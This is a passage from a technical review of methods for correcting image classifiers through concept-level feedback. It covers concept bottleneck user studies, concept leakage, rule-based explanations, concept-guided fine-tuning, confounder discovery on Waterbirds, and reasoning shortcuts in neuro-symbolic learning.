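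Even a low rate of mistaken changes can add up, because most values are right to begin with. Suppose 10 of the 60 values a person sees are wrong. At the rates for emails, she would correct about two wrong values and change four or five right ones. At the rates for birds, she would correct about three and mistakenly change two or three. Users of Proto-RSet also removed many more parts than were clearly confounded.

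Some of the changes counted as mistakes on the emails may have reflected reasonable readings that differed from the dataset's concept labels. Language models had generated those labels, guided by experts' labels for some of the emails. When two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the test items, they agreed on 90% of the values for the birds but only 74% for the emails.

The boxes also gave people no way to express doubt. Bogani and colleagues allowed only "detected" and "not detected" because they feared that intermediate values would confuse people. Collins and colleagues had already devoted a 2023 paper, *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, to people who are unsure of their corrections.

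Among people who could change concepts, 36% on the emails and 35% on the birds never did. Excluding them raises the group's average accuracy on the birds from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the 79% average for people who saw only a label. The researchers take this as evidence that actively using the controls matters.

However, people who click on boxes may also look more carefully. Bogani and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because leaving out inactive people did not improve results on the emails by a comparable amount. Their detailed results make this argument less convincing, because the emails also showed an increase. On the birds, the odds of a right answer were 1.98 times as high as when working alone for the whole group, and 2.69 times as high for its active members. On the emails, they were 1.65 times as high for the whole group and 2.04 times as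 high for its active members.

### What there was to gain

People classified 88% of the bird pictures correctly when they changed at least one concept, and 79% when they changed nothing. For the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues suggest that correction helps when people find the task hard and the concepts easy to recognise.

The two models also differed in how much correction could improve them. When the researchers gave the second stage of each model the dataset's concept values instead of the detected ones, the bird model's accuracy on the 59 test pictures rose from 81.4% to 100%. The email model's accuracy rose only from 92.3% to 93%, so someone who set every box on every email to the dataset's value would hardly have improved the model's labels. This may explain the lack of benefit on the emails just as well as the vagueness of the concepts does.

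The perfect score on the birds also shows how much testing with a simulated expert can overstate a model's accuracy. The researchers had chosen six concepts whose values differ between the two species, so a complete set of true values identifies the species. A simulated expert would therefore have scored 100%, while the real participants scored 83%.

Using the controls did not make people trust the model more. The claim that the system could outperform a human novice got less agreement from people who changed concepts than from people who saw only a label. Perhaps checking the concepts made the system's errors more obvious. An exploratory analysis of the bird data suggests that concept errors can lead people to reject a correct label, mainly when they cannot fix the errors, but the effect was small and the evidence weak.

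None of these participants was an expert. According to Bogani and colleagues, Furby and colleagues (2025) had people with expertise in dermatology correct a bottleneck model on a realistic image task. But that study had no comparison groups that worked without support, received only labels, or received concepts they could not change, so it cannot establish what the corrections contributed. The study also had laypeople correct a model of the card game blackjack, but each group had only 13 people.

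### An expert who is right four times in five

With real participants, researchers cannot choose how often the corrections are wrong. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, made this possible by generating both the pictures and the corrections. Their pictures show imaginary robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A robot's type depends on a score, where each term in brackets is 1 if the robot has the feature and 0 if not:

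$$s = 6\,(\text{closed mouth} + \text{round body} + \text{round head} + \text{antennae} + \text{triangular ears}) + 8\,(\text{pointed feet}) - 3\,(\text{knees}) - 2\,(\text{elbows}) - 16.5$$

Robots with a positive score are almost always Glorps. For example, a robot with a closed mouth, a round body and a round head, but none of the other features, scores 18 − 16.5 = 1.5 and is a Glorp. If it also has knees, it scores −1.5 and is a Drent. Knees can therefore change the class in a close case, but the pictures are only 32 pixels wide and the model detects knees no better than chance.

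The researchers compared three correctors. The first always gives the true value, and the second is a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept. The third is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answers questions about a sharper version of the picture. A program decides what to ask them by estimating how likely a correction is to change the classifier's prediction. It skips pictures where this probability is 20% or less, and asks about the concepts most likely to change the prediction.

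The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model whose concept list contains seven of the eight features in the score, all except elbows. In the last two rows, the researchers used a simpler rule that makes 87.5% of the robots Glorps:

| Robots and number of concepts corrected | Before | Always right | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, up to one | 84.5% | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
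| Equal classes, up to three | 84.5% | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| Equal classes, all | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| One rare class, up to one | 83.9% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 84.7% |
| One rare class, all | 83.9% | 97.3% | 90.6% | 87.5% |

When the classes were equally common, an ordinary network without concepts scored 88%. The bottleneck model clearly outperformed it with perfect corrections. With the simulated expert, the bottleneck model did about as well as the network after one correction and worse after more. When one class was rare, a program that called every robot a Glorp would score 87.5%, and the model corrected by the language model never did better than that.

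On the equal classes, the simulated expert helped more with one correction than with several. An answer helps on average only if the person is more reliable than the detector. On knees, the expert is right 80% of the time and the detector 50%, so asking the expert raises the accuracy of that value by 30 percentage points. If the detector for head shape is right 95% of the time, asking the same expert lowers accuracy by 15 points. An expert who answers all seven questions gets every one right about 21% of the time ($0.8^7$).

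The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, yet it was far less useful than the simulated expert. Its errors were concentrated on knees, where it was right only half the time. Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by swapping only the two correctors' answers about knees. With one correction on the equal classes, the language model's result rose from 83.9% to 88.5%, and the expert's fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model, and a stronger one might recognise the knees.

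Human errors probably resemble the language model's more than the simulated expert's. A feature that is hard to detect automatically is often hard for a person to see too, so people may make most of their mistakes on the concepts that most need correcting. A person's average accuracy would then overstate how useful the corrections are.

### When a true answer does not help

Because of leakage, even a person who corrects concepts perfectly can make a model worse. Skirzyński and colleagues trained another bottleneck model on concept labels that CLIP had generated. A single true correction per robot lowered the model's accuracy from 71.9% to 60.8%. The researchers then replaced the model's graded concept values with its own yes-or-no answers, without correcting any of them. Accuracy on the affected robots fell almost as much as it had with true values, so most of the harm came from leakage.

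They found the same pattern in photographs of skin lesions. With concepts labelled by clinicians, supplying the true value of every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. With automatically labelled concepts, supplying every true value lowered accuracy slightly, from 69.7% to 68.8%, and correcting only one or two concepts lowered it to between 60% and 62%.

The model's design also affects how much a correction changes the prediction. One variant, ProbCBM, replaces a corrected concept with one of two learned codes, for "present" and "absent". Training makes these codes match the concept detector. The detector cannot distinguish robots with knees from robots without them, so the two codes for knees end up nearly identical. As a result, the person's answer barely changes the prediction.

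Corrections also take time, which the same benchmark measures with pictures of completed Sudoku puzzles. The model has to decide whether a puzzle follows the rules, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It passes uncertain puzzles to a person, who checks individual concepts. The measure of work saved is

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of puzzles the model decides} - \text{average share of concepts a person checks}$$

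The researchers set the model to be 99% accurate on the puzzles it decides. On clearly legible puzzles, it saved 79.8% of the work without any checks and 81.9% when a simulated person, who never made mistakes, checked up to three concepts per uncertain puzzle. When the simulated person checked as many as necessary, the model decided more puzzles but saved only 74.5% of the work. Results varied a lot between training runs, so these differences are uncertain.

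### Supplying the concepts and the rules

People can correct only the concepts that someone has listed. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated experts who compiled their list from a limited sample of robots. These experts saw only six of the ten foot shapes and listed each as a separate concept, although all that mattered was whether the foot was pointed or flat. In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the other four shapes. The list had no concept for their feet, so no correction could supply that information. With every listed concept corrected, the model was right about 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others.

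Experts can also harm a model with a plausible but wrong rule. In another test, the researchers required that knees never count against a robot being a Glorp. The rule might seem reasonable, because both types can have knees and the detector cannot identify them. Training then set the weight on knees to zero. Accuracy without corrections rose because the model no longer relied on a useless detector, so someone who tested only the uncorrected model would have kept the rule. But correcting every concept now added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the rule, because the most valuable correction, to knees, no longer had any effect.

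Concept names can also mislead people. Bogani and colleagues renamed some of the bird attributes to make them easier to understand. A detector trained on labels for "brown crown" was shown to participants as "crested head", which the instructions explained as a small tuft of feathers. A participant who carefully checked for a tuft was therefore correcting a detector that had learned to recognise a colour. Another detector, trained on the colour of the nape, was shown as "warm-coloured eyebrow".

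Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, ask specialists for both the concepts and complete rules over them. Their system, FLUENT, explains a classifier's label by choosing the rule that best fits the picture. For photographs of bees, it has four concepts and three rules:

- A bumble bee has a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs.
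- A green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs.
- A hairy leg bee has a fuzzy body and dense hair on its hind legs.

Both the classifier and the concept detectors make mistakes, so FLUENT estimates how often each of them is wrong from labelled test pictures. It then scores each rule $r$ for a picture $x$:

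$$w(r,x) = \Pr(\hat\ell \mid \ell(r)) \sum_{c\,\models\, r}\;\prod_{i\in r}\Pr(\hat c_i\mid c_i)\,\Pr(c_i)$$

The first factor is the probability that the classifier gives the label $\hat\ell$ to a bee of the rule's class $\ell(r)$. The sum covers every combination of true concept values $c$ that satisfies the rule. For each concept $i$ in the rule, the product multiplies how common the value $c_i$ is by how often the detector answers $\hat c_i$ when that value is true. FLUENT selects the rule with the highest score and reports that score's share of the total as a measure of confidence.

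This example uses invented numbers to show how FLUENT resolves a conflict between the classifier and the concept detectors. The classifier labels a picture "bumble bee", but the detectors report a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs, which fits the hairy leg bee. Suppose half of all bees have dense leg hair, and the detector reports it for 90% of bees that have it and 30% of bees that don't. Suppose also that the classifier labels 90% of bumble bees and 5% of hairy leg bees "bumble bee". The fuzzy body factor is the same in both rules, so it can be left out. The bumble bee rule scores 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135, and the hairy leg rule scores 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0225, so FLUENT chooses the bumble bee rule and treats the report of dense hair as a probable detector error.

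A weaker classifier could reverse the result. If it labeled 40% of bumble bees and 30% of hairy leg bees as "bumble bee", the scores would be 0.06 and 0.135, and FLUENT would explain the picture with the hairy leg rule.

FLUENT explains predictions but does not correct them. The classifier's label stays the same even when the selected rule belongs to another class, and editing a rule does not retrain anything. The rule also does not describe how the classifier reached its label. If the classifier recognised bumble bees by the flowers they visit, FLUENT could still show the rule about fuzzy bodies, because separate detectors supply the concepts. A specialist might then approve a classifier that relies on a confounder.

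Replacing the classifier's label with the class of the selected rule would not be a safe correction either. On artificial pictures, the replacement would have raised one weak classifier's accuracy from 39.0% to 85.3%. On bee images, it would have lowered accuracy for all 12 image networks that Mirhaji and colleagues tested, by 1.5 to 21.8 points. One network labelled 99.7% of the bee images correctly, but the rules selected for it were right for only 85.8%, even though the rules' average confidence was 0.967.

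The bee figures are uncertain because all 600 test photographs were also used to estimate the classifier's error rates. The researchers also assumed, without checking each photograph, that every bee of a group shows the same features.

The three rules cover only 9 of the 16 possible combinations of the four concepts. For instance, a green sweat bee that has not yet collected pollen satisfies none of them. FLUENT assumes that exactly one rule is true of every picture, so it cannot report that none applies. The score can also favour short rules, because each additional concept multiplies it by another number below 1. Specialists therefore have to anticipate incomplete and unusual cases as well as describe typical ones.

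Rules also still require labelled pictures. The four bee detectors needed 4,119 labelled training examples, and another 577 to estimate their error rates. Bogani and colleagues trained their six bird detectors on 28,470 concept labels from other species. On pictures of the two sparrows, only 60% of the concepts these detectors detected were actually present, and they missed a third of the concepts that were present.

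Mirhaji and colleagues have proposed, but not completed, a user study comparing their explanations with heat maps, free text and no explanation. Bogani and colleagues did not give heat maps to any group, so their results cannot show whether people find a model's mistakes more easily with concepts or with heat maps.

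## Correcting large pretrained vision models by naming concepts

People choose the concepts in a concept bottleneck model and label the training pictures with them. Many current classifiers instead start from a large pretrained network whose units do not correspond to any list of words. NeSyBiCor can retrain the filters of such a network from a list of concepts, but its tests covered only two or three kinds of scene at a time. Newer methods get the concepts from language models and vision-language models. This makes it practical to correct hundreds of classes, but a program makes choices that an expert would otherwise make.

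### Which attribute is to blame

*Discover and Cure* (2023), by Wu and colleagues, was an early step in this direction. It gives the example of a network that associates cats with beds and therefore does badly on dogs on beds and cats on desks. Earlier remedies gave more weight in training to pictures that a first network had misclassified or had classified too confidently. Such reweighting can help, but it doesn't reveal which attribute caused the errors, which could be a pillow, the whiteness of the sheets or their wrinkled texture.

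Wu and colleagues' method, DISC, looks for the attribute in a concept bank, a ready-made collection of named concepts. For each class, it measures how unstable each concept is across data environments, which are different groups of training pictures. Whiskers should be evidence for a cat in every environment, but a bed is good evidence only where most of the cats lie on beds. DISC treats the unstable concepts as confounders and intervenes in training to reduce the network's reliance on them. It then repeats the search on the changed network.

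The method can only find confounders that are in the bank. Comparing groups reveals a confounder only if its link with the class varies between the groups. If every large cube in every group is grey, grey will look as stable as the shape.

### Turning words into regions

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, correct networks that already recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Three of their four networks are vision transformers. The procedure runs without a person:

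1. The language model GPT-4o-mini lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
2. GroundedSAM, a system that outlines whatever a phrase describes, looks for each concept in 30 pictures of the class. The program discards concepts that appear in too few of them. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes, just under four per class.
3. GroundedSAM outlines the remaining concepts in each training picture, and the program merges the outlines into one mask.
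4. Fine-tuning pulls the network's heat map towards the mask.

The heat map comes from AttnLRP, a method designed for transformers. It passes the predicted class's score backwards through the layers, dividing it at each step among the patches that contributed. The total stays the same, so the map shows how the score is distributed over the picture. After rescaling, each patch $p$ has a relevance $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1.

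If $S$ is the set of patches inside the mask and $\bar S$ the set outside it, the loss on the heat map is

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

The first term falls as relevance inside the mask rises, and the second falls as relevance outside it drops. Suppose a picture has four patches. The beak has a relevance of 0.2, the wing 0.5, and two background patches 0.8 and 0.1. The first term is then 0.58 and the second 1.03. The 0.8 background patch accounts for more than half of the total, so training pushes hardest to lower that patch's relevance.

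A network could minimize this loss but lose its ability to classify. Elisha and colleagues therefore add a cross-entropy term whose target is the class the network itself predicts, not the correct label. This keeps the corrected network close to the original but also reinforces wrong predictions. Fine-tuning with the correct labels instead produced a smaller gain on difficult pictures. The fine-tuning uses only 1,500 pictures, three for each of the 500 classes, though checking the concepts beforehand takes 30 per class.

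The method joins the two levels of feedback. One short list of concepts applies to every picture of a class, as a rule would, but the method turns the list into a mask for each picture. Nobody has to draw these masks, but like hand-drawn ones, they cannot separate colour from shape. Given the word "grey", GroundedSAM could at best outline the grey cube. Merging the outlines also discards the concept names, so the loss cannot require the network to give the beak more weight than the wings.

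What counts as proper evidence depends on the language model. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that concepts can lie outside the object, such as water as support for recognising a duck. But recognising ducks by water is a fault that many researchers try to remove. Anyone who wanted the network to ignore water would have to check the language model's lists of concepts.

### What concepts add to an outline of the object

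To find out whether concepts matter, Elisha and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the same loss but an outline of the whole object as the mask. They tested on pictures that differ from the training set in various ways. ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard networks get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects against varied backgrounds and from varied angles. ImageNet-R consists of artworks, cartoons and sculptures. The table gives the accuracy of one vision transformer, ViT-B:

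| Test pictures | Before | Object outlines | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ordinary) | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.3% |

Concept masks did better than object outlines on every set, but outlines alone produced 8 of the 10 points gained on ImageNet-A and more than 90% of the gain on ObjectNet. Outlines that GroundedSAM drew from the class name worked about as well as exact ones, so naming the class, such as "bird", gives most of the benefit of listing its parts. Concepts have their clearest advantage on ordinary pictures, where concept masks raised accuracy by 1 point and object outlines lowered it by 1.3.

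Comparisons with earlier heat-map methods lead to a similar conclusion. On artificial pictures of rotated objects, ViT-B's accuracy was 40.3% before correction. Ross and colleagues' penalty, adapted to fine-tuning, raised it to 44.8%. RobustViT, which fine-tunes with object masks, raised it to 51.7%, and concept masks raised it to 52.2%.

Elisha and colleagues also removed parts of the loss. Removing the term that rewards relevance inside the mask hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. When they removed the term that penalises relevance outside the mask, accuracy fell from 24.1% to 19.1% on ImageNet-A but by only 0.6 points on ObjectNet. Most of the gain on ImageNet-A therefore came from penalising relevance in the background, while on ObjectNet either term alone produced nearly the full gain. The reward term mattered more for artworks, where removing it eliminated 2 of the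 2.5 points gained.

The corrected networks improved just as much on classes that were not used in fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, the average gain over the four networks was 7.3 points for the 500 classes with concept lists and 8.0 points for the other 500. Elisha and colleagues see this as evidence that the networks reason better in general. But a list of a bird's parts contains no information about which parts of a truck to use, so the networks probably learned a useful general habit of relying less on an object's surroundings, rather than rules about particular classes.

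The paper's absolute figures need some caution because they differ between experiments. ViT-B's accuracy on ObjectNet after correction is 42.3% in the comparison with object outlines but 54.3% in the main results. On ImageNet-A, all four networks are within 0.3 points of one another in the main results but range from roughly 24% to 32% in the breakdown by class. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons across experiments.

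None of these test sets isolates a known confounder, so the gains show that the networks became more robust, but not that they stopped using any particular feature. For specialised fields such as medical imaging, Elisha and colleagues recommend a language model for that field or a list of concepts from experts. GroundedSAM has trouble with parts that cover less than 2% of an image, so it could miss some of the signs an expert would name.

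### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

Expert lists help only if the expert knows what to look for. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, train a vision-language model to describe pictures in short phrases that people can read through for anything suspicious. The model writes 16 descriptions of each picture, and CLIP scores how well each description $c$ fits its own picture $x$ compared with the others in a batch $B$:

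$$R(c,x) = \log\frac{\exp(t_c\cdot v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'\in B}\exp(t_c\cdot v_{x'}/\tau)}$$

The vectors $t_c$ and $v_x$ are CLIP's representations of the description and the picture, and $\tau$ is 0.07. In a batch of three pictures, a description scores −0.39 if its similarity is 0.30 to its own picture and 0.20 to each of the other two. A vague description scores −1.10 if its similarity is 0.25 to all three pictures. Training makes the model favour high-scoring descriptions over low-scoring ones, without using labels or human judgements.

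Xiang and colleagues trained the model on wildlife photographs and then applied it, unchanged, to 29,967 photographs of skin lesions. Some of these photographs show benign lesions beside coloured calibration patches. A classifier can therefore learn to associate the patches with benign lesions, which is dangerous if a malignant lesion is photographed with one. The model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being given any information about the patches.

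The researchers grouped similar phrases into clusters and selected the ten that best identified the pictures with patches. They removed 6,463 training pictures that matched these clusters and retrained a linear classifier on the rest. The filter's precision was 95.5% and its recall was 83.4%, which implies about 1,200 pictures with patches stayed in the training set.

To test the filtering, they inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had labelled correctly. The patches changed 74.9% of these predictions to "benign" before filtering and 59.9% after it, so the correction prevented only a fifth of the errors.

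The remaining 1,200 pictures may be one reason. Another may be that the classifier still received the same concept values, including those for patches. It uses a weighted sum of these values, so a person could also have set the weights on the patch concepts to zero. Xiang and colleagues compare the filtered classifier only with the unfiltered one, so it is unclear whether zeroing the weights would have worked better.

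Even the improvement of 15 points may not come entirely from reduced reliance on patches. Nearly all the removed pictures showed benign lesions, so the filtering also made benign lesions less common in the training data. A classifier that predicts "malignant" more readily makes fewer of the mistakes counted in this test. The paper does not report accuracy on benign lesions before and after filtering, which would help separate the two effects.

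The researchers also chose the ten clusters using labels that showed which pictures had patches. Anyone with those labels could remove the pictures directly, without concepts. In practice, a dermatologist without the labels would have to notice the patch phrases among all the others, and the study doesn't test how often she would.

### Finding confounders inside the network

A phrase like "green circular patch" describes something in the pictures that the classifier may not use. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, therefore look for concepts inside the classifier. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of a vision transformer's computation with only a few units active at a time. Each unit then tends to respond to one recognisable thing, and the connections between units form what the researchers call a concept circuit.

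The transcoder's weights indicate how strongly a unit $s$ in an earlier layer feeds a unit $t$ in a later one. This weight $w_{s\to t}$ can be large even for two units that are almost never active together, so the researchers multiply it by how often both are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t} = \Pr(a_s>0 \text{ and } a_t>0)\; w_{s\to t}$$

They checked this measure on 50 ImageNet classes by fixing each class's ten most important units at their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. When they chose the units by $w_{s\to t}$ alone, accuracy fell only to 48%.

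To find confounders, the program takes the unit with the most influence on a class and looks for other units that feed strongly into it but are rarely active in pictures of that class. It found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had identified both by other means.

Chen and colleagues call the discovery automatic, but a person still has to look at the pictures that activate a unit to find out what it represents, and then decide whether the feature should count. The method could flag a genuine part that is usually hidden, such as a bird's feet, as a confounder. Mistaking a confounder for a cause is more serious. The method classifies a unit as a cause if it is strongly connected and often active with the class, so it would accept the grey of the large cube as a proper reason. The researchers try to prevent this by combining pictures from three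 collections, but this only helps if the confounder is less common in some of them. Two example classes are also too few to show how often the method raises false alarms.

Inspecting units one by one is slow in a large model. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemanticLens, a system that lets people search the components of vision-language models by meaning and steer the model by changing its activations. The researchers stress that an interactive system must respond within about a second to avoid interrupting the user's train of thought. Their paper presents a software architecture and does not test whether such steering removes confounders.

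### What the waterbirds benchmark still measures

Chen and colleagues tested correction on Waterbirds, the standard benchmark for confounders in the background. Its makers pasted birds onto pictures of land or water so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. The difficult test pictures break this pattern. A linear classifier on top of CLIP's last layer relied heavily on the background:

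| Correction | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Delete named land concepts in the last layer (SpLiCE) | 97% | 60% |
| Switch off units specific to one background | 95% | 71% |
| Switch off the same number of random units | 100% | 22% |

Of these methods, SpLiCE comes closest to correcting a model in words. It represents CLIP's output for a picture as a combination of named concepts, and a person deletes those that belong to the background, such as "bamboo" and "forest". This raised accuracy by 12 points on pictures of waterbirds on land.

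Chen and colleagues' own method gained 23 points without anyone naming a concept. Someone must first sort the training pictures by whether the background is water or land. The method then finds the units that matter for each group. It keeps the units that matter for both, which should represent the birds, and fixes the others at their average values.

Both columns of the table show accuracy on birds pictured on land. A correction that simply made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often would also raise the second column and lower the first. Accuracy on landbirds over water would reveal such a shift, but the comparison, like earlier work, leaves that group out. The last row shows that switching off units can bias the classifier towards one answer.

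Some other pretrained models may not have this fault at all. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds to measure how well learned concepts isolate a confounder. They dropped the test because DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer did not seem to pick up the confounder in the first place. Their score divides the improvement from a correction by the largest improvement possible:

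$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{corrected}} - \text{acc}_{\text{original}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{acc}_{\text{original}}}$$

If the original classifier is 95.0% accurate and the ideal one 95.5%, a random change of 0.25 points counts as half of the possible improvement. Dhimoila and colleagues mention the problem only briefly and give no accuracies or explanation. Perhaps these models represent the birds so clearly that a linear classifier gains little from using the background.

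The benchmark is still difficult for networks trained in other ways. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, fine-tuned a convolutional network and a vision transformer on Waterbirds. Accuracy was 96.8% on average but 75.8% in the worst group. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object are confounders, average accuracy was 94.7% and worst-group accuracy was 47.7%. A result on Waterbirds is therefore informative only if the uncorrected model has been shown to rely on the background.

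### Corrections that come too late

Wang and Lu's subtitle states that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". The removal takes place inside the network, while the cue is still in the picture. The researchers run the classifier on a picture $x$ and on a copy $x'$ without the cue, such as the same bird on a different background. At a chosen layer $l$, they take the values at the cue's location in the first run and replace them with those from the second. They then measure how much of the cue's effect on the class score $z$ disappears:

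$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

Here $z_l$ is the score after the replacement. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 5 with the water and 3 without it. If replacing the values at an early layer gives 3.2, then $W_l$ is 0.9, so the replacement has removed most of the water's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 4.8, $W_l$ is only 0.1.

$W_l$ eventually fell to a low value and stayed there in 86 to 93% of the picture pairs, depending on the network and dataset. This typically happened about 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other positions, so replacing the values at its original location no longer helped.

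Wang and Lu measured how far corrected predictions were from those for the cue-free copy of a picture, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no correction. On Waterbirds, deleting the cue from the input picture still left a difference of 0.36. The edited picture must have differed from the cue-free copy in some way, because the classifier's predictions depend only on the picture it is given and it cannot retain a cue from another version.

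The finding does matter for corrections that target a region. Wang and Lu's method, Evidence Reset, chooses a suitable layer for each picture and replaces that layer's values at the cue's location with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 93.8%, compared with 91.4% when the method always used the best fixed layer. Every new picture needs a mask of the cue, so the method requires pixel-level feedback for as long as it is used.

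A late correction can still work if it changes how the network weighs its information instead of replacing values in one place. In the same comparison, DFR, which retrains only the last layer, raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8%. But its predictions remained at a distance of 0.61 from the cue-free ones, compared with 0.14 for Evidence Reset. The background still affected the probabilities even when the predicted class was right, so worst-group accuracy alone can make a correction look more complete than it is.

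## Rules obeyed with the wrong concepts

A model can satisfy an expert's rule on every training picture and get every label right, yet use concepts that do not mean what their names suggest.

The risk is greatest when a model must learn its concepts from only the rule and the final labels. The detector in the CLEVR-Hans model avoided this risk because it was trained on labels for every attribute. Such labels are expensive, so many neuro-symbolic systems do without them and rely on the rule to determine what the concepts mean.

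### Five digits and four sums

The small benchmark MNIST-Half shows how a network can obey a rule with the wrong concepts. Each training example consists of two images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, labeled only with their sum and not with the individual digits. The network predicts a digit from 0 to 4 for each image, and a fixed rule adds the two predictions. Only four combinations occur in training: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

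Let $\phi(d)$ be the name the network gives to images of digit $d$. The first sum requires $\phi(0) = 0$, and the second then requires $\phi(1) = 1$. The other two give

$$\phi(3) = 5 - \phi(2), \qquad \phi(4) = 6 - \phi(2)$$

No name is higher than 4, so $\phi(2)$ must be at least 2. That leaves three possible readings:

| Reading | Name for 2 | Name for 3 | Name for 4 | Sum for 2 and 3 | Sum for 2 and 4 |
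|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| First false reading | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Second false reading | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

All three readings give the right sum for every training example, so they have the same loss, and more examples of the same four sums would not help. The error appears only with a new combination of digits. For images of 3 and 4, the false readings give 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 7.

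The first false reading gives 2 and 4 the same name, "3", and the second gives 1 and 3 the same name, "1". Requiring different digits to have different names therefore rules out both readings, even though the requirement doesn't mention any particular digit.

### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a false reading a reasoning shortcut. They define it by two conditions:

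$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta,\mathcal{D},K) = \max_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'},\mathcal{D},K) \quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(C\mid X)\not\equiv p^*(G\mid X)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average log-probability of the correct labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$ when the model applies the rule $K$. The first condition means no other weights $\theta'$ would predict these labels better. This excludes ordinary mistakes, which longer training or more data could correct. The second means the network's concepts $C$ for a picture $X$ differ from the true concepts $G$.

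In their main example, a self-driving car must stop if the light is red or there are pedestrians on the road. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still always stops when it should. But if developers reuse the network's concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians in front of it.

Marconato and colleagues also count the readings that fit the training data. Assuming that a picture determines its true concepts and that these determine the label, the number is

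$$\sum_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbb{1}\big\{\beta_K(\alpha(g)) = \beta_K(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in training}\big\}$$

A reading $\alpha$ replaces the true concepts $g$ with the network's names for them, and $\beta_K$ calculates the label from those names. The total is the number of readings that always lead to the right label. For MNIST-Half it is 3: the intended reading and two shortcuts.

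The count depends on the rule, the combinations of concepts that occur in training, the set $\mathcal{A}$ of readings the network can express, and the training objective, which can include more than the labels.

A system may learn shortcuts even from complete data. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on sums of two digits, with every possible pair in the training set. They collected 30 runs of each that predicted the labels almost perfectly, and found shortcuts in 83% to 100% of them. For instance, a network that receives both images together can classify 1 and 3 as 2 and 2, which have the same sum.

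When the researchers made the systems read each digit separately, the shortcuts disappeared from every run. This is expected if one network reads both images, because each digit $d$ also appears paired with itself. That pair requires $2\phi(d) = 2d$, so the network has to name every digit correctly.

### Checking the rules before training

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the possible readings as solutions to a set of logical constraints. Their program encodes the rules in answer set programming, excludes the intended reading and searches for any other that satisfies the rules. It needs no trained network, so developers can run it before they collect any pictures. If every digit must have its own name, the program is guaranteed to find a shortcut whenever one exists.

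A simpler check would be to swap two names and see whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the intended reading is the only one, every such swap must break a rule. But other readings can exist even when every swap breaks a rule. Suppose three images are named 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each name to be one higher than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, yet the names 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy the rules.

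The full search can be very slow, because deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Checking a false reading is quick once it is found, but no known method can quickly rule out all false readings in every case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient repair from a list of candidates is NP-hard.

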